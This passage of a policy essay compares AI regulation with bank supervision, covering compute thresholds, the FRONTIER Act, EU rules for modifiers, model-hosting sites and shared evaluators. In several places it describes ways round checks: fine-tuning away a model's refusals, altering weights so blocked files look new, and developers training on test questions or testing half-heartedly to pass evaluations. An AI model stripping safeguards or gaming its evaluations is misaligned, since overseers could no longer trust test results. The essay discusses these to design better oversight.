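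Supervisors were also short of staff. The Fed's supervisory workforce shrank by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent. The deposit insurer blamed staff shortages for its slow response to problems at Signature Bank, which also failed in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023).

### Counting the frontier

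AI regulators have far fewer frontier developers to watch than the Fed has banks. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* said in July 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projects roughly 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI extrapolated trends in investment, chip performance, the length of training runs and the number of models released each year, then estimated how many models would pass the threshold in three scenarios.

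| Scenario | Models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 | By the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

If Crowell & Moring's estimate of a "handful" is right, the total is closer to the conservative scenario than to the median. But developers don't always disclose their training compute, so the true number could be higher.

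The projections cover only "notable" models, such as those that set records, attract many citations or have many users. This excludes many models well below the frontier. When Epoch AI made its projections, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 operations, but only 156 of them counted as notable. As the frontier moves further past 10^26 operations, the projections will miss more of the models above that level. They also count a base model and its fine-tuned versions as one model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together count once.

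The growth comes largely from keeping the threshold fixed. Epoch AI also projected that 11 notable models in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, which is the median of a range from 3 to 56 across its scenarios. A threshold that rose with the largest run could therefore keep the list of covered models short, but it would drop older models that were still as dangerous as when they were new.

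### Whether ten developers need a cutoff

A shortage of supervisors justifies a size cutoff only if there are more firms than the agency can examine closely. With only ten frontier developers, the compute threshold would already have narrowed the list enough for a regulator to inspect all of them. Adding a $500 million revenue threshold would save only the time needed to inspect the frontier developers below it. Some of those might deserve more attention than the rest, for example because they are growing quickly or plan to publish their models' weights.

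The number of staff needed depends on how closely the regulator wants to supervise developers. ARI wants continuous supervision modelled on the Fed's. As a rough guide, the team supervising SVB had 15 full-time employees at the end of 2022. Examiner hours that year came to about 1,650 per employee, close to a normal working year. At the same intensity, supervising ten AI developers would take about 150 people, and supervising 50 would take about 750. An AI company might need fewer examiners than a bank because it has no loans to check, or more because nobody has settled how to test its models.

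An AI agency has fewer inspectors than staff, because some staff write rules, do research or work with other governments. Qualified people may also be harder to find than money. ARI suggests using a national laboratory's special powers over hiring and pay. It expects the government to have enough expertise, but probably not enough people to examine every developer continuously as the number of developers grows. Even if private firms took over much of the work, ARI would have the government do some examinations of every type of risk, so that officials could check the firms' results.

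The state laws require less of officials than this. If ten large developers sent quarterly summaries of their internal risks, officials would receive 40 documents a year, which one well-qualified person could read. In Illinois, the Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general will receive full reports of the state's required audits only if they request them. Someone in either office must then understand a report well enough to notice what it leaves out.

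Even with so few companies, the state offices have decisions to make. These include which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports by urgency, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice.

A revenue threshold could also repeat SVB's problem with rapid growth. Because the state laws use the previous calendar year's revenue, a developer that passed $500 million in February 2027 would not owe the full set of duties until January 2028, and it could release several powerful models before then. The compute threshold works better here because the basic duties apply as soon as a developer begins training a frontier model. State officials could use a developer's early reports to prepare for closer supervision, which the Fed's examiners felt unable to do for SVB.

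### Thousands of fine-tuners

No agency could supervise fine-tuners the way the Fed supervises banks. Hugging Face hosted 1.2 million models when Hawkins and colleagues studied deepfakes. Spending one hour on each would take more than 700 people a full year. By then people would have uploaded many more, and inspectors would have missed every model shared privately.

Most of that time would also go to harmless models. If ten modifiers in every 10,000 are dangerous, an inspector who spends an hour on each will need an average of 1,000 hours to find each dangerous one, even if an hour is always enough to recognise the danger. Those hours would usually be better spent at a company about to publish a powerful base model.

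But regulators can also find dangerous developers without inspecting them one at a time. Hawkins and colleagues, a team of three, found tens of thousands of deepfake models by searching model-sharing websites. Regulators could do the same, follow up complaints, or look first at the most downloaded models. These searches work like the quick look at ten small developers in the earlier example. They would still miss a fine-tuner who avoids popular websites and obvious labels.

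### Inspections and duties

A shortage of supervisors limits what a regulator can do, but many safety duties take little of a regulator's time. A developer can keep records of its tests without an official reading them, and a ban on lying about a model's dangers needs an investigator only when somebody suspects a lie. If 1,000 small developers each sent a two-page notice every year, and each notice took 15 minutes to read, reading them all would take 250 hours a year, about a hundredth of the time the Fed spent on SVB in 2022.

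Quarles's complaint about the 31 findings is a fair argument against asking developers to report too much. Reports that nobody reads prevent little harm, and many minor reports can hide an important one. Officials also have to decide which warnings to follow up, and SVB shows that even a correct warning may not get the problem fixed. This is a good reason to keep small developers' reports short and to ask for them only when something important happens.

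The shortage of supervisors therefore justifies giving small developers fewer inspections, but not excusing them from every duty. It also doesn't explain why the three states' civil penalties for failing to report an incident apply only to large frontier developers. Fining a smaller frontier developer for hiding a serious incident would take up officials' time only after they had found evidence of the incident, and the case would then probably be among their most urgent.

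## Rules that reach small developers without treating them as large ones

Legislators have options between exempting small developers and giving them a large company's duties. Someone who accepts that compliance costs small developers more, but doubts that their models are safer, might want a few cheap duties for everyone. Someone who thinks small developers are dangerous mainly because of the models they build on might regulate the publishers of those models. Someone worried only about the shortage of inspectors might want websites or independent testers to do some of the checking.

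The table gives rough judgements of how five such designs compare. A legislature could combine several of them.

| Design | Harm it reaches best | Cost to a small developer | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum duties for all, more for some | Hidden incidents and false safety claims | A few hours a year | Stay below the line for the heavier duties |
| Testing base models for foreseeable modification | Help with weapons and hacking from modified models | Nothing for most; high for one that trains its own base model | Test half-heartedly, or publish from another country |
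| Duties on those who modify a model heavily | Poorly documented new models built on old ones | Nothing below the line | Make a cheap modification |
| Duties on websites that host models | Openly shared harmful models | An upload form, and the risk of wrongful removal | Move to another site or share privately |
| Sector-wide tests and shared evaluators | Flaws that many products inherit | Little | Keep the product private |

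### A few duties for everyone

Banking's core principles apply even to the smallest bank. The lighter tier of SB 53, by contrast, covers only developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, so most small developers have no duties under the law.

The EU's threshold is a thousand times lower. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose models says a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The model's provider must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. DeepSeek's V3 is well above this threshold, though far below the American one.

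The EU doesn't require providers of free, open-source models to write the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary. These basic duties do little to prevent attacks, though, because the EU requires safety testing and incident reports only for models with systemic risk.

The basic duties most useful for preventing catastrophes are probably telling the truth about known dangers and reporting serious incidents. SB 53 requires both of frontier developers, but AGORA's copy of the law shows two gaps. The law encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. It also counts the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. Legislators could close both gaps without asking small developers for a safety framework or an audit.

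Critics can reply that these duties will leave honest hobbyists with paperwork while anyone planning harm ignores them. That is a good reason to prefer duties that begin only after an incident, since they require almost nothing of a developer in a year without one. Prosecutors could also pursue a developer for hiding an incident without having to prove that the developer caused the harm.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

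On 23 July 2026, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced a federal bill with tiered duties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, led by California Republican Jay Obernolte, and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees. Obernolte said the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

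The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers. Developers in each tier also owe the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports that include risk assessments; incident reports |
| Large | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
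| Very large | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would improve on the state laws in several ways. It recalculates revenue and spending on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing developer would move up within weeks of crossing a threshold instead of waiting for the next calendar year. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count as a critical incident, whether or not it hurt anyone. Trahan's office describes penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation of the transparency and reporting duties, and doesn't limit them to large developers.

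However, a developer must meet both the revenue and the spending test to count as large. A company that had spent $5 billion in three years but earned $40 million in revenue would stay in the lowest tier. Anthropic's framework would cover that company based on its spending alone.

The bill would also let a new official in the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. If smaller models became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. States couldn't pass their own, because the bill would stop them from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate how people use AI.

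Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline for a different bipartisan AI safety bill on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Any law with tiers gives firms a reason to stay in a lower one. Kress and Turk report that between 2003 and 2006, when the $10 billion threshold in American banking hardly mattered, banks just below it outnumbered those just above it by about 20 percent. By 2015 to 2017, when important rules began at that threshold, they outnumbered them by more than three to one. AI developers would usually have less to gain by staying in a lower tier, but legislators still have a reason to limit how much the requirements increase from one tier to the next.

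### Relief for growing companies in Europe

The EU tried to soften one such step in 2026. Its AI Act gave small and medium-sized enterprises some help with compliance, but a company lost that help as soon as it outgrew the category. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends much of the help to "small mid-caps", the next size up. The EU published it on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it took effect three days later.

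Small mid-caps can now use simplified templates for technical documentation, and the outside bodies that check certain high-risk systems must accept them, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Small mid-caps also get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test a system under a regulator's supervision. But they must still meet the main obligations, such as managing risks and documenting the system, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

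This is sensible relief if compliance costs are mostly fixed, because it makes compliance cheaper without exempting companies from it. It helps companies that build high-risk products, such as hiring tools, more than those that train base models. It also raises the company size at which the regulatory burden jumps, but doesn't remove the jump.

The EU could borrow another idea from bank regulators. *Simple, resilient and proportional* recommends building safeguards into the conditions a bank must meet to qualify for simpler rules, and calls transitional rules essential so that banks don't keep moving in and out of the category. For AI, a regulator could let a small developer use the short form only if a basic test found no dangerous abilities, and give it a year to adjust once it grew too big to qualify.

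### Testing a base model for what others will do to it

If a small developer's power to do harm comes mostly from the base model it builds on, the developer of that base model can do the most to prevent that harm. A law could require the base model's developer to test foreseeable modifications before publishing the weights. It would train away the refusals, fine-tune the model on dangerous material, connect it to search and hacking tools, and measure what it could then do. OpenAI did much of this with gpt-oss. The law would also have to specify which results should stop a release, because otherwise a developer could run every test and publish the weights regardless of the results.

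Existing laws only partly address models that outsiders can modify. SB 53 counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment, but its list of what a safety framework must cover doesn't mention versions that outsiders might make. The FRONTIER Act is more explicit and lists releasing weights and enabling a new kind of fine-tuning as examples of a "substantial modification" if they call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer releasing the weights of a previously closed model would then need a new transparency report.

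The EU requires providers of systemic-risk models, including open-source ones, to carry out adversarial testing and reduce the risks they find. The Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking these rules since 2 August 2026. But many open-weight models fall below the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, so the Commission would have to designate them one by one for the rules to cover them.

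Most fine-tuners would pay nothing under this design. A small company that trains its own base model could face a large bill, since thorough tests can cost millions. A regulator could reduce the bill by starting with a cheap test of the model with its refusals removed, and requiring more tests only if the model did well on dangerous tasks. But it shouldn't exempt the company for being small. Kress and Turk cite research that found risky lending to businesses moved from large banks, which had to undergo stress tests, to community banks, which didn't. If only large AI developers had to test before release, smaller ones might publish the kinds of models that large ones held back.

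A developer could also evade the duty by making only a feeble attempt to create a dangerous version during testing, then concluding that the model is safe. Outside testers with early access to the weights and a realistic budget would make this harder, but they couldn't stop a developer from publishing from a country without such a rule.

Open research that needs model weights would suffer most if developers decided that publishing them wasn't worth the trouble. Supporters of testing can point out that OpenAI released gpt-oss after it passed the company's tests, and that a developer can share a riskier model with vetted researchers under contract. Such contracts would help established laboratories more than students or independent researchers the developer has never heard of.

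### The EU's one-third rule

Another approach puts duties on modifiers themselves, but only those who change a model a great deal. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. It then has to document its changes and the new data it used, but not the rest of the model. This rule doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that when a provider fine-tunes its own model, it is still the same model, however much compute the provider uses.

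DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the threshold for anyone modifying it is a third of that, about 1.1 × 10^24. Further training of the whole model takes as many operations per token as the original training did, so a modifier crosses the threshold only by training on more than about 4.9 trillion tokens, a third of the original 14.8 trillion.

| Further training of V3 | Operations | Share of original compute |
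|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens, such as a law firm's contracts | 2.2 × 10^18 | 0.00007% |
| 300 million tokens | 6.7 × 10^19 | 0.002% |
| 1 trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10^23 | 7% |
| 5 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10^24 | 34% |

Only the last of these would make the modifier a provider. The second uses as much text as O'Brien and colleagues did when they tried to teach their filtered models dangerous biology, but it is 16,000 times too small to make the modifier a provider. Removing a model's refusals can take far less.

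According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, if a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the compute used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. If someone taught an image model a real person's face by running a home computer for 15 minutes at 100 trillion operations a second, that would take 9 × 10^16 operations. The computer would have to run for more than ten years to reach the lower threshold.

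Most harmful fine-tuning falls below the line because it uses abilities the model already has. The line also rises with the compute used to train the base model. Someone modifying a model trained with 10^26 operations could use up to 3.3 × 10^25 more without becoming a provider, though the EU would presume that a model trained from scratch with that much compute posed a systemic risk. Two companies that modified a model one after the other might also both stay below the line.

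The Commission set the line high so that the vast majority of developers could build on existing models without much regulation. That is reasonable for a rule about documentation and copyright. Customers need to know about the changes when a company trains a model on trillions of new tokens, but not when a law firm adds some contracts. The rule fails only if legislators expect it to prevent misuse.

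A rule against misuse would have to depend on what the modification does, and the guidelines contain the beginnings of such a rule. According to Freshfields, the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and meeting the one-third compute threshold creates a presumption that it does. The Commission also says that each case needs its own assessment, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A modifier who made a model much more dangerous using little compute might therefore count as a provider, but the Commission's summary suggests that it plans to rely on the compute figure.

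Legislators could instead place a duty on anyone who knowingly removes a powerful model's safeguards and then publishes the result. This duty wouldn't apply to the law firm, even if its fine-tuning had accidentally weakened the safeguards. Safety researchers might object, because they remove safeguards to study how to make better ones. The law could let them do so freely as long as they didn't publish the weights, but other researchers would then find it harder to check their work. It would also be difficult to prove that an anonymous modifier acted knowingly.

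### Websites that host models

Most people who modify models want others to find their work, so they upload it to a few popular websites. A law could require those sites to ask each uploader for the base model and a working contact, search for obviously harmful models, remove illegal ones when someone reports them, and stop people from uploading the same files again. These rules would work well for models that make sexual deepfakes, because their makers advertise whom each model imitates. A host can also act quickly once it knows about a problem, as PyPI did with LiteLLM.

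Current laws mostly deal with images and apps instead of model weights. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires websites that host users' content to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission has been able to enforce this since May 2026. But deleting an image doesn't affect the model that made it, which can produce another in seconds.

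The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services of every size, probably including sites that host models, to let people report illegal content and to give reasons when they remove something. The 2026 omnibus added a ban on explicit deepfakes to the AI Act, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes it as a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of real people. Such a ban depends on what an app does, so a one-person developer can break it as easily as a large company.

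Civitai's history shows the limits of pressure on platforms. After payment companies pressed it to act, it banned all models of real people in May 2025, and users moved thousands of the banned models to Hugging Face. Two months later it blocked visitors from Britain instead of complying with the Online Safety Act, which requires websites to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Some platforms may be small companies, and rules that only large companies could afford to follow might drive users to sites that don't moderate at all.

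Uploaders can get round a block on known files by changing a few weights so that the file looks new, or by using private chat groups. Platform duties would still reduce casual use, because a person who has to search private groups for a deepfake model may give up, though a determined attacker who wants help with a weapon would probably keep looking.

Platforms that fear penalties may remove too much. A model with its refusals removed could be a criminal's tool or part of a published experiment, and a moderator may not be able to tell which. Uploaders should be told why their model was removed and have a quick way to appeal, and the law could let platforms restrict a research model to verified users instead of deleting it. This would slow some open research, but much less than a general ban on publishing modified models.

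### Testing many products for the same weakness

The designs so far deal with one developer or one model at a time, but Kress and Turk propose testing small banks as a group. American law exempts small banks from the individual stress tests that large ones face, so supervisors would base the group test on the financial reports small banks already file.

Supervisors would use the results to decide what to examine next, not to make any bank raise capital or stop paying dividends. Kress and Turk cite an estimate that about a fifth of banks with less than $10 billion in assets would have failed the Federal Reserve's 2018 stress test. The estimate comes from the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, so it may not be neutral. But bank-by-bank examinations can miss this kind of result.

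An AI regulator could try the same attacks on 100 randomly chosen derivatives of a popular base model. If one attack worked on 60 of them, it would probably work on between 50 and 70 percent of all the model's derivatives, whether there were 1,000 or 100,000. At $500 per model, the top of the usual range for a simple automated test, the tests would cost $50,000. The regulator would then know whether to contact the base model's developer or leave the matter to individual firms.

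Bank supervisors have an advantage over an AI regulator because every bank files reports. An AI regulator could download publicly released derivative models, but it would need the large providers' help to test products built on closed models. It would also miss anything a firm kept private. The tests should also cover shared tools such as LiteLLM.

Publishing the results could show attackers which weakness to use. Security researchers usually tell the supplier first and wait for a fix before they publish. That works less well for open weights, because many firms will keep using the old version. The regulator might have to publish only the share of products affected and privately warn the firms it could identify. Outside researchers could do much of the testing if the law protected them, and Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for good-faith safety research.

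### Sharing the evaluators

Small developers could also share the cost of testing their own products. Suppose a good test costs $200,000 to build and $500 to run. One developer alone would pay $200,500, while fifty developers sharing the test would pay $4,500 each. A levy on large developers, like the levies in the New York and Illinois laws, could reduce that further.

Brundage and colleagues would base how much testing a developer needs on how close it is to the frontier, not on its revenue. Developers of frontier systems, defined as those no more than a year behind the best, would start at the lowest level of assurance. Companies closest to the state of the art would soon move up to the next level, where auditors get more access and rely less on what the company says. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight models would easily qualify as frontier systems, whoever made them.

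Few auditors have the expertise to test for biological weapons, hacking and poor security on their own. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract parts of the work. The FRONTIER Act would let its licensed verifiers subcontract specialised tests as long as they remained responsible for the whole assessment. The Act would require only very large developers to use these verifiers, but smaller companies could pay to use the tests once the verifiers had built them.

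A developer could cheat by training its model on the test questions, so evaluators would have to keep some of them secret and replace them regularly. The developer could also choose the most lenient evaluator. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and an official body to oversee the auditors. A common fund that assigned evaluators to small developers would do more to prevent it, because an evaluator would no longer depend on pleasing the company it tested.

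If fifty developers share one test and it misses a dangerous ability, all fifty will release their models with false confidence. A second evaluator with independently written tests would reduce this risk, and the developers could split that cost too.
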